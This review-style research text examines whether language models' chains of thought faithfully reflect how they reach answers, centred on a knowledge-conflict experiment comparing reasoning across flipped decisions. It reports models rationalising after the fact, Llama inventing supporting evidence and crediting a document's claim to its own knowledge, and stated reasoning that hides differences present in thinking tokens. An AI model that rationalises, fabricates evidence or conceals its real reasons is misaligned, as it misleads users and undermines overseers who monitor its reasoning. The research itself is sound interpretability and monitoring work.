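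Even with this allowance, most steps scored very low. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, a Qwen-2.5 model's steps averaged about 0.03, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which the model appeared to check its own work scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative" and find them mixed in with steps that matter.

However, the method may undercount early steps because it measures the answer immediately after each step. If much of the problem is still unsolved at that point, the correct answer may be improbable whether or not the step is altered, even if the model will need the step later. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

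### Evidence from the model's internals

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study what a model computes instead of, or alongside, the steps it writes, which tests on the text cannot show. They built a simplified substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its components influenced one another on the way to an output. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

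The model gave that description after its answer, so it was not a chain of thought, but another of their cases does involve one. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from that suggestion. Since 0.8 times 5 is 4, it wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as though it had calculated that value. This is clear evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, because the hinted answer produced the step that supposedly supports it. It does not show how often this happens, since Lindsey and colleagues examined individual prompts and found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of those they tried.

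Probes can cover far more cases in less detail. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract particular information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from activations in the opening part of their reasoning. They also forced the models to answer at the same points, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same text and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

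On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement over the chain, where 0 means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and still 0.227 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

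They call reasoning "performative" when the text reads as deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, and the model might not be using that information yet. This is less likely given that stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right.

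Some of the deliberation was real. Models backtracked or reported a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether these remarks coincided with the shift. Such a remark is therefore a sign that the model was uncertain, but not a reliable record of when the shift happened.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters this way. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that roughly correspond to concepts, to find the concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared concepts reduced the probability of the answer far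 more than removing the same number of other active concepts.

However, the amount of overlap barely predicted how large an effect the shared concepts had. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some concepts that influenced the answer never appeared in the chain's text. Internal similarity between reasoning and answering is therefore weak evidence that the chain is faithful.

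### How dependence varies with difficulty

Most of this work suggests that answers depend more on the chain when the task is hard for the model. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems, varying how many numbers the model had to add. Reasoning changed a model's answer more often on harder sums, but larger models' answers to the same sums changed less often. Boppana and colleagues likewise found that on the same MMLU questions, probes could generally predict the final answer earlier in larger models. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and one model may need a chain to answer a question that another can answer without it.

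Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested a more specific explanation, that models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. They gave four small open-weight models the same exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has very little text for models to learn from. They replaced one word in each chain of thought with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, such as medicine and religion, this shifted the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. On mathematics and logic questions, the effect showed no clear trend across languages, presumably because the models have to work those answers out in any language.

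Comparing individual questions gives a similar result. On knowledge questions, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For mathematics and logic, the counts were 73 and 40. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, so they may not be typical. Still, every language had the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain the gap between languages. The result shows only that answers depend more on the chain in languages with less text, which Resck and colleagues describe as higher faithfulness.

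Zhao and colleagues dispute that harder problems bring more faithful reasoning, because they found many decorative steps on AIME. This is compatible with the other results, since a model may need a chain to solve a hard problem even if most sentences in that chain contribute very little. Knowing that the answer depended on the reasoning is therefore not enough to identify which parts it depended on.

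### Different verdicts on the same text

*RFEval* seems to contradict the pattern more directly. Its faithfulness rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%), whereas Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended most on the written reasoning when the questions involved algebra. The two tests measure different behaviour, and a model may depend heavily on its own calculations yet discard a bad one that somebody else inserted. In mathematics, a flawed argument tends to lead to a contradiction, and a model that resolves it without saying so fails Han and colleagues' test. Legal questions allow several defensible arguments, so a model can follow the inserted one without reaching a contradiction.

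Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared methods on the same collections of chains, which were already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Their own method, VERITAS, translates a model's activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. It then records how those words change from layer to layer and over the course of the chain, and a simple classifier learns which patterns go with each label. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3, using a simpler version of VERITAS. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing would score 50%.

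| Method | BonaFide | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | 54% | 58% | 70% | 72% | 51% |
| A language model reading the chain | 58% | 67% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| A probe on the chain's last token | 82% | 73% | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| VERITAS | 83% | 73% | 71% | 76% | 60% |

On the BonaFide chains, the probe is right far more often than the truncation test, which is barely better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the truncation test does better than the probe. The two methods must therefore disagree about many individual chains, and neither is generally better. Reading the chain never scores above 67%, and it does worse than guessing on the biology questions in the last column. VERITAS is more consistent, but it is trained on the labels, so it inherits any mistakes in them and the labellers' definition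 of faithfulness.

Researchers also interpret the same alteration differently. Lanham and colleagues find it reassuring when an answer survives rewording, because this suggests that the wording contains no hidden code. Resck and colleagues count a shift away from the original answer after rewording as a sign of faithfulness, because their rewording altered the chains substantially and changed the answer twice as often as the one-word mistakes they introduced. Both choices make sense for the texts involved, but results for "paraphrasing" in two papers may measure opposite things.

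Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, checked whether tests based on the four kinds of alteration measure the same property. They trained models to score better on one test and measured their scores on the other three. If the tests all measured the same thing, raising the score on one should nearly always raise the others. Scores on another test rose in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that the tests measure related but distinct properties, and that gains on a single test can be misleading.

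## An experiment comparing the reasoning behind opposite decisions

In an experiment published in May 2026, Jeripity Venkata measured how much a model's reasoning differs when the model reaches opposite decisions on the same question, without editing the reasoning. The experiment used knowledge conflicts to get opposite decisions from one model.

### Knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict arises when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) first studied this problem formally in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They paired questions with passages that contained the answers, then replaced each answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model asked whom the United States fought in the First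 World War can answer Taiwan, based on the passage, or Germany, based on its training. The model in their example answered Germany.

They summarised this tendency as a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute answer. If a model keeps the original answer on 20 of 100 questions, gives the substitute on 50 and says something else on 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. Longpre and colleagues wanted the ratio to be low, since a system that looks up documents should use them. The ratio rose with model size in the models they tested, which were all small by today's standards.

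In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, passages that contradicted facts all five had repeatedly got right. The models usually adopted the passage's answer, except on a dataset whose false claims were easy to spot. Only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict.

A chain of thought either mentions a planted cue or doesn't. In a knowledge conflict, though, the answer depends partly on how well the model knows the fact, which is a matter of degree and comes from the model's own training. Jeripity Venkata calls a chain's accuracy about how well the model knows the fact "introspective faithfulness". Testing it requires an outside estimate of that knowledge.

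### How fame and instructions affect the choice

The estimate comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built from the public database Wikidata for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Each question asks for one property of one subject, such as the director of a film. Mallen and colleagues used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss it on the web. Counting mentions in the training data would have taken a lot of computing, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released that data. Page views are a useful but rough proxy. For GPT-3, the correlation between page views (on a logarithmic scale) and correct answers was about 0.4. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 was right only 19% of the time.

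*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 PopQA questions and five models to test whether page views also predict how a model resolves a conflict. For each question, Jeripity Venkata drew a distractor of the same type as the right answer, for instance another director, and wrote a one-sentence document asserting it. When given only this sentence and the question, most of the models followed the sentence almost every time (99.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.4% for GPT-5.5). They followed it less often when the conversation already contained their own earlier answer, and least often when the subject was famous. The table gives the share of questions on which each model switched to the distractor when its earlier answer was in the conversation.

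| Model | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Famous subjects | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% | −0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% | −0.45 |

The coefficients come from a logistic regression that relates the odds of following the document to the natural logarithm of page views. A coefficient of −0.38 means that a one-unit increase in the logarithm, or about 2.7 times as many page views, multiplies the odds by e^−0.38, or 0.68. If a model follows the document on 90% of questions at one level of fame, its odds are 9 to 1. At 2.7 times the page views, the odds fall to about 6.2 to 1, which means it follows the document on 86% of questions. Across the five models, the odds fall by 31% to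 40% for each one-unit increase.

Gemini has the largest coefficient, although its percentages barely change between groups. Its estimate is by far the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.10, and the effect weakens when the analysis includes responses that match neither answer. Jeripity Venkata treats Gemini's result as only suggestive, but the effect of fame is clear in the other four models.

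Instructions had a larger effect than fame. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the question and document the same but told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, every model followed the document essentially always. Under the second, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek V3. An instruction can therefore reverse a model's decision without changing the model's knowledge of the subject.

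More convincing documents can overcome such an instruction. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and gave it passages alongside the questions. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The one-sentence documents in *Three Regimes* may have been easier to dismiss because they offered no supporting detail and their distractors were chosen at random from the right category.

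### Questions, models and prompts

For the May 2026 experiment, Jeripity Venkata took 200 PopQA questions, 100 with the most page views and 100 with the fewest, each with a distractor. Some distractors were too absurd to use, such as Che Guevara, who died in 1967, for a question about the recent novel *Americanah*. Jeripity Venkata removed eleven questions for this and similar reasons, six before drawing the sample and five afterwards.

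The eight models include two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with thinking switched on and one with it switched off. Any difference between the two versions therefore comes from the thinking feature and not from the underlying model. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 reason only when a prompt asks them to, while DeepSeek R1 always writes thinking tokens. Both versions of Claude ran at temperature 1, which lets the wording vary at random, because Claude's thinking mode requires it. R1 kept its default temperature, and the other models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of that variation.

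Each question appeared under three of four conditions.

| Condition | Questions | What the model saw |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Famous | The question, an earlier answer in the model's own voice, then a user citing a source that contradicts it |
| C2 | Obscure | The same as C1 |
| C3 | All | The document, with an instruction to answer only from it |
| C4 | All | The document, with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge |

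In one of the C2 conversations, the user asks who directed an obscure film called *Supercock*, and the conversation shows the model correctly answering Gus Trikonis. The user then invites the model to reconsider by writing, "I found a source that says the director is David Nutter", and asking it to think step by step. C4 has no earlier exchange. Its prompt contains a document with the same claim about Nutter, but the model has permission to ignore the document, because the prompt also includes an instruction to answer "based on your own knowledge" and a warning that the document "may contain errors".

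Jeripity Venkata inserted the earlier answer in C1 and C2 from the records of the previous study and states that the same models had produced it. However, the published *Three Regimes* study lists GPT-5.5, not GPT-4o, and does not include DeepSeek R1, so it is unclear where the earlier answers for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 came from.

All prompts required the same order of output. The model first wrote its reasoning, then rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave its final answer. An automated procedure assigned one of three labels to each response:

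- FOLLOW, if the final answer matched the distractor. A sentence such as "David Nutter is not the director" did not count.
- RESIST, if the final answer matched a correct answer.
- NEITHER, for everything else, including hedged replies, lists of several answers and new mistakes.

In C3, which checked that the models understood the documents, the models followed the document in 95% to 99% of cases and never resisted it. Asking eight models 200 questions in each of three conditions produced 4,800 responses. After Jeripity Venkata excluded the NEITHER responses and the responses to the five questions removed late, 3,805 remained.

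### How the flip pairs arise

Each pair consists of two responses by one model to the same question, one from C2 and one from C4. It is a flip pair if one response is labelled FOLLOW and the other RESIST, and a same-answer pair if both have the same label. The prompt changes in both kinds of pair, so both groups include any effect that this change alone has on the reasoning. The groups differ in whether the decision also changed.

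Because C2 used only the obscure questions, every flip pair concerns an obscure subject. The reported averages correspond to roughly 110 page views a month. C1 was the matching condition for famous questions, but Jeripity Venkata did not compare it with C4. The similarity results therefore don't cover conflicts over well-known facts, where *Three Regimes* found the most resistance.

The labels narrow the set further. A model that ignores the document and repeats a wrong answer of its own has resisted in the ordinary sense, but its response counts as NEITHER. A flip pair requires a model to give the right answer to an obscure question under one prompt and the distractor under the other. With 100 obscure questions and eight models, the experiment allowed up to 800 comparisons. It produced 71 flip pairs, which Jeripity Venkata reports as 19.6% of all the C2–C4 pairs. That implies about 362 usable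 pairs, roughly 291 of them same-answer pairs.

The questions in the flip pairs do not appear to be unusual. Their subjects had about as many page views as those in the other pairs, and the chains were about the same length (185 tokens against 179). Average confidence was slightly lower in the flip pairs (3.28 against 3.52), and the mix of question types differed somewhat, but neither difference was statistically significant.

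### Scoring the similarity of two chains

Jeripity Venkata measured similarity in three steps. The first removes phrases that would make the chains look different only because the prompts were different. It covers three classes of phrase:

- references to the conversation, such as "you mentioned"
- references to the document, such as "the document says"
- references to the model's own knowledge, such as "based on my knowledge"

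These include the words with which a model states which source it is relying on, so the comparison concerns the rest of the reasoning.

The second step converts each remaining text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Jeripity Venkata created the vectors with a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. According to *MiniLM-v2*, a Qualcomm page for software developers, each vector has 384 numbers and the model was trained on more than a billion pairs of sentences.

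The third step takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For example, with two entries instead of 384, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 below, for a similarity of 0.96, compared with 1 for identical texts.

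To find out what unrelated reasoning would score, Jeripity Venkata also compared 500 random pairs of chains in which the same model answered two different questions.

### The reasoning changed little when the decision changed

| Pairs compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite decisions (71 flip pairs) | 0.784 |
| Different questions, same model | 0.140 |

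The flip pairs were 5.6 times as similar as the random pairs and 96% as similar as the same-answer pairs (0.784 ÷ 0.817). The model's reasoning varied greatly with the question but only slightly with the answer it was about to give.

The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the decision had no bearing on similarity, a gap this large would turn up about 1% of the time. Cohen's d is 0.34, so the two averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random same-answer pair would be more similar than a random flip pair about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Someone who knew only the similarity score would therefore be poor at guessing whether the model had changed its answer.

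Jeripity Venkata repeated the comparison with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L uses no embedding model, so a quirk of MiniLM would not affect it. The gap appeared again and was somewhat larger (d = 0.45).

One of the flip pairs comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking switched off. The question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the distractor was "politician". Under both prompts, Claude described Seki as a Japanese amateur astronomer, mentioned Comet Ikeya-Seki of 1965, and added that Seki plays or teaches the guitar. Under C2, it then said there might be "another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician" and followed the document in its answer. Under C4, it wrote that the claim "does not align with what I know" and rejected the document. It rated its confidence at 4 both times. The two chains have a similarity of 0.916.

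Everything Claude recited about Seki supports the same answer, astronomer, so a reader who saw only those facts would expect Claude to reject the document both times. The two chains differ in a sentence or so near the end. This pair is more alike than most, however. Jeripity Venkata describes it as representative of the 23 pairs, about a third of the 71, that scored at least 0.85.

### GPT-4o was the exception

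The models differ in a way the average doesn't show. In the table below, a negative number means that a model's reasoning was less similar when its decision changed, as one would expect if the reasoning reflected the decision. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the pairs, and the p-values come from shuffling the "flip" and "same-answer" labels to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

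| Model | Flip pairs | Difference in similarity | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.132 | −0.188 to −0.077 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | −0.061 | −0.19 to +0.08 | 0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 10 | −0.057 | −0.11 to −0.01 | 0.121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | −0.036 | −0.11 to +0.03 | 0.276 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 13 | −0.031 | −0.10 to +0.03 | 0.320 |
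| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 7 | +0.026 | −0.01 to +0.06 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 10 | +0.030 | −0.01 to +0.06 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | +0.047 | −0.01 to +0.10 | 0.319 |

Only GPT-4o shows a reliable difference. Jeripity Venkata read five of its flip pairs and found that GPT-4o stated specific facts under C2, such as a birthplace in Hattfjelldal, Norway, but wrote under C4 that it lacked specific knowledge of the subject. The lengths of the two chains differed no more in flip pairs than in same-answer pairs, so the lower similarity is not simply due to one chain being much shorter.

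GPT-4o also accounts for most of the overall gap. Weighting each model's difference by its number of flip pairs gives an average of −0.033, which matches the gap between 0.784 and 0.817. About two-thirds of that comes from GPT-4o's 12 pairs. Without them, the weighted average is about −0.013. In this experiment, GPT-4o's reasoning changed noticeably with its decision, while any change in seven versions of other models was too small to detect.

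With so few pairs, failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none. The result for Gemini with thinking off is borderline because its interval just excludes zero but its shuffling test is not significant. DeepSeek R1's interval is wide enough to include both a difference larger than GPT-4o's and a substantial one in the opposite direction. Jeripity Venkata warns against drawing conclusions about R1 or Llama individually.

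### Thinking tokens changed more, mainly in Gemini

All the figures so far are for the stated reasoning. Switching thinking on changed these figures little. Claude's two versions differ by 0.004 in the table and Gemini's by 0.026. But Young had found many more references to planted cues in thinking tokens than in replies, a result that Jeripity Venkata cites under other authors' names. Jeripity Venkata therefore also ran the similarity test on the thinking tokens of the three models that returned them.

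Across these models' flip pairs, the average similarity was 0.709 for the thinking tokens and 0.787 for the stated reasoning, so the thinking differed more between opposite decisions than the text written for the user did (p = 0.033). Almost all of this gap came from Gemini, where the difference was −0.139 over 13 pairs. Claude's was +0.009 over 7 pairs. Jeripity Venkata concludes that, at least in Gemini, the stated reasoning smooths over differences that the thinking preserves. The paper does not give the average similarity of thinking tokens in same-answer pairs, so readers can't tell how much of the lower figure is due to thinking tokens varying more in general. Claude's result is even harder to interpret because Anthropic's interface may have returned only a summary of the thinking.

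Luo and colleagues found a similar split between newer models from the same developers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models flagged the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it more often in the justification. A user who sees only Gemini's reply may therefore miss a conflict that appears in its reasoning, but this is not true of all models that reason before replying.

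### Which source the reasoning credited

The similarity test deliberately ignores statements about sources, so Jeripity Venkata examined those separately. An automated search of the 2,263 responses that followed the document looked for ones that presented the distractor as something the model already knew, with phrases such as "I know" or "from my training". It flagged 15.2% of Llama's responses and between 3.6% and 6.2% of every other model's. A manual check found that about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, so these figures are upper limits. Jeripity Venkata puts Llama's true rate at about 9%.

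Some of the real cases involve invented evidence. When asked about The Hague, with Douglas County as the distractor, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. When asked about "Load", with "platform game" as the distractor, it claimed that a platform game called *Load* exists, which Jeripity Venkata also classes as invention. In both cases, Llama presented the document's claim as independently confirmed, which hid the real reason for its answer.

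The search also found a response in which Gemini concluded in its reasoning that the document was wrong but followed the document in its final answer. This was the only confirmed case of reasoning that openly contradicted the decision, even though most of the reasoning was about the same for either decision. The models nearly always wrote at least a short passage that fitted the answer.

In Luo and colleagues' data, all five models were much more likely to keep their own answer when the reply flagged the conflict between that answer and the document's than when it did not. But some replies, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, flagged the conflict and still adopted the document's answer, so a reader could not tell from the warning alone which answer the model had chosen.

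### The author's conclusion and stated limits

Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought written under a knowledge conflict is knowledge recitation, which stays about the same whichever way the model decides, and that only a small part, the decision justification and confidence, changes with the answer. Jeripity Venkata therefore says that for somebody monitoring a model, "the logical argument is the wrong thing to read", and recommends watching the model's expressed confidence instead, which was weakly related to the decision.

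The paper lists several limits on these findings. Seventy-one flip pairs are enough to support a claim about the average, but not about most individual models. Removing three classes of phrase leaves other stock wording, such as list structures and standard hedges, which may make any two chains look more alike than their content is. A model may respond differently to an earlier answer that the experimenter inserted than to one it has just written. The four main analyses, including the similarity comparison, were exploratory, and Jeripity Venkata did not adjust the results for having run all four.

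Page views also measure how famous a subject is, not whether a model can recall a particular fact about it. Even on questions about famous subjects, 46% of the C4 responses that followed the document concerned facts the model had got wrong without it, so there was no correct answer for the document to override. All the questions ask for single facts, so the results may not carry over to mathematics, multi-step problems, or reasoning about whether to refuse a dangerous request.

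Finally, the test is correlational. Jeripity Venkata did not edit the chains, as Lanham and colleagues did, or look inside the models, and claims only to have checked whether the text varies with the decision and with external measures of the model's knowledge. The similarity scores would be the same whether two nearly identical chains helped produce the answers, with the few differing words determining which answer followed, or the prompt fixed both answers before the reasoning began.

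## What a text-similarity score can and cannot show

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, flip pairs scored 0.784 and same-answer pairs 0.817. We can't call this difference small without knowing how far the score falls when a text keeps its subject but reverses its conclusion, and it may hardly fall at all.

### A reversed sentence can score 0.95

The simplest text vectors are word counts, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. If neither text repeats a word, the cosine formula becomes

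cosine = shared words / √(words in text 1 × words in text 2)

Suppose one text consists of ten different words and the other of the same ten plus "not". The score is 10/√(10 × 11), or about 0.95, although the second text denies what the first asserts. Adding "not" to a longer text lowers the score even less. With 100 different words instead of ten, the score would be about 0.995.

Sentence-embedding models such as MiniLM use a neural network to process the words together and produce one vector, rather than counting words. In principle, the network can learn to keep a sentence and its negation far apart, but whether it does depends largely on its training.

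Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 embedding models, including the version of MiniLM that Jeripity Venkata used. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and changed each slightly, for example by negating the verb or replacing one word with a synonym. Most of the models trained on the same broad mix of data as MiniLM rated the negated sentence as more similar to the original than the synonym version. This is probably because much of that data pairs questions with answers, and a negated answer still answers the question. Only 0.24% of the data consisted of examples labelled as agreeing or contradicting, which do teach the difference. Most models trained mainly on such examples were very sensitive to negation.

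In one example, *BaIT* (Nolan, van Mourik and Tilbury, 2022) uses the same MiniLM model to compare three sentences from news articles with a headline about people fleeing floods in Gaza after Israel opened dams.

| Sentence compared with the headline | MiniLM | Model trained on agreement and contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities opened dams and flooded the area | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| There are no such dams in Gaza | 0.632 | 0.389 |
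| Local people dump waste there | 0.087 | 0.156 |

MiniLM scores the denial lower than the confirmation, but scores both far higher than the unrelated sentence. This is only one example, and the sentences differ in other ways besides whether they agree with the headline.

Chains of thought are longer than single sentences, and a small change can have little effect on the similarity score of longer texts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a different embedding model on texts averaging 116 words, roughly the length of the chains in the flip pairs. Each text was compared with a near-copy that altered one fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium, and with a rewrite that kept every fact. The near-copies scored 0.992 on average and the rewrites 0.827, and the near-copy scored higher in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part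 of their lower score, but the near-copies still scored higher on average where the rewrites had expanded the text least.

Embeddings do better in other tests. In *MOLDCAST* (2026), a benchmark built from Wikipedia edits, cosine similarity ranked a contradicting sentence above a paraphrase for only 1.2% of queries. The paraphrases had to keep every number and every capitalised word. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models on four kinds of small change in meaning and found that they detected explicit negation most reliably.

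Differences in wording probably explain much of this disagreement. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. For example, an instruction to withhold a study drug and the same instruction with "administer" had a similarity score of 0.9608. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases written in these usual ways, the reversal moved the vector less in all 180 comparisons. When both versions were equally close to the original in wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. With wording matched in this way, the two best embedding models had a 79% to 90% chance of scoring a random paraphrase higher than a random reversal. The model in the commercial system that Frias audited did little better than guessing. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind,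 but they suggest that embeddings contain some information about meaning, which differences in wording can easily outweigh.

Two chains of thought about the same obscure film director will share names, dates and places whatever they conclude. A high similarity score is therefore good evidence that two chains discuss the same subject, but weak evidence that they make the same argument.

### What the 96% means

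The most quoted result of the experiment is that the similarity score for flip pairs is 96% of the score for same-answer pairs (0.784/0.817). This is a ratio of two cosine scores, not a share of the text, so it does not mean that 96% of the reasoning stayed the same.

The ratio also treats 0 as the score for unrelated reasoning, whereas random pairs in the experiment scored 0.140. Chiang and colleagues correct for such a floor with

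adjusted score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

This gives 0.749 for the flip pairs and 0.787 for the same-answer pairs, a ratio of 95%, so the choice of floor makes little difference. (These figures, the gap without GPT-4o and the sample size below are recalculations from the published averages, not results that Jeripity Venkata reports.) But the ten-word sentence also scored 95% of an exact copy's score, even though its meaning had been reversed.

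The experiment has no score for pairs of chains whose arguments are known to differ. Suppose someone rewrote the chains so that each gave honest reasons for the opposite answer, and the rewritten chains scored 0.78 against the originals. The flip pairs' 0.784 would then be about what faithful reasoning should produce. If the rewritten chains scored 0.50 instead, the reasoning in the flip pairs would have changed far less than it should have. Nobody has measured this, so it is unclear whether the gap of 0.033 is large or small.

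The GPT-4o results provide a partial check on the method, because it detected a clear drop in similarity in that model's flip pairs. But GPT-4o's responses contained facts under one prompt and a disclaimer of knowledge under the other. That is a change of topic, which embeddings detect well. The drop doesn't show that the method would detect a difference between two arguments based on the same facts.

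Without GPT-4o, the average gap shrinks to about 0.013, and the ratio for the other models would be roughly 98%. Their reasoning then looks even more stable, but this also means that the average does not describe a tendency all eight models share.

The second similarity measure, ROUGE-L, does not resolve the problem, because it depends on wording even more directly than an embedding does.

### Problems with the comparison

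Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" before scoring, which may have deleted the stated reason for the decision. In a knowledge conflict, the model decides which source to trust, and an explanation of that choice would naturally use such phrases.

The Seki pair seems to contain an example. As published, the chain that rejected the document includes the words "He is a politician, but this does not align". The model probably wrote that the document described Seki as a politician, and removing that phrase turned a reported claim into an assertion. Removing such phrases was also less necessary than it seems, because the same-answer pairs already allow for the difference between the prompts. Reporting the scores with and without these phrases would have shown how much of the decision they expressed.

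The two prompts also differ in that C2 has a user challenging the model's earlier answer, while C4 has an instruction for the model to rely on its own knowledge. For the models that ran at temperature 0, this change is the obvious cause of a flipped decision, so a complete explanation would mention the challenge or the instruction. The similarity score doesn't check for such mentions, and the removal of phrases may have deleted some of them. The same-answer pairs can't show whether a chain mentions that the prompt changed the decision, either.

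Excluding the responses labelled NEITHER also left only about 362 of the 800 possible pairs. Under C2, the share of responses to the obscure questions with that label ranged from 22% (Llama) to 51% (Gemini with thinking off), and some of these were hedged replies. A model that gives a firm answer under one prompt and hedges under the other has changed its decision, and its reasoning may well have changed too. The experiment excludes such pairs, so it may underestimate how closely reasoning follows decisions.

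The 3 to 13 flip pairs per model are also far fewer than the comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the overall one (d = 0.34) at the usual 5% threshold, with four same-answer pairs for each flip pair, a study would need about

(1 + 1/4) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.34² ≈ 85

flip pairs for each model. Claude's intervals do appear to exclude a drop as large as GPT-4o's, but intervals from 7 or 10 pairs are not very reliable. The 71 pairs are also less varied than eight models would suggest, because 40 of them come from the two versions of Gemini and the two versions of Claude.

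MiniLM also may not have processed every chain in full. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a discussion on the model's official page, luciancap001 quotes the model card as saying that the model cuts off input after 256 word pieces by default. The discussion also notes that someone had raised a related setting to 512, so the limit may depend on the software. The average chain in the flip pairs is 185 tokens long and would fit under either limit. Longer chains could lose their endings, where a model usually explains its choice, and two chains that differ only at the end would then look identical.

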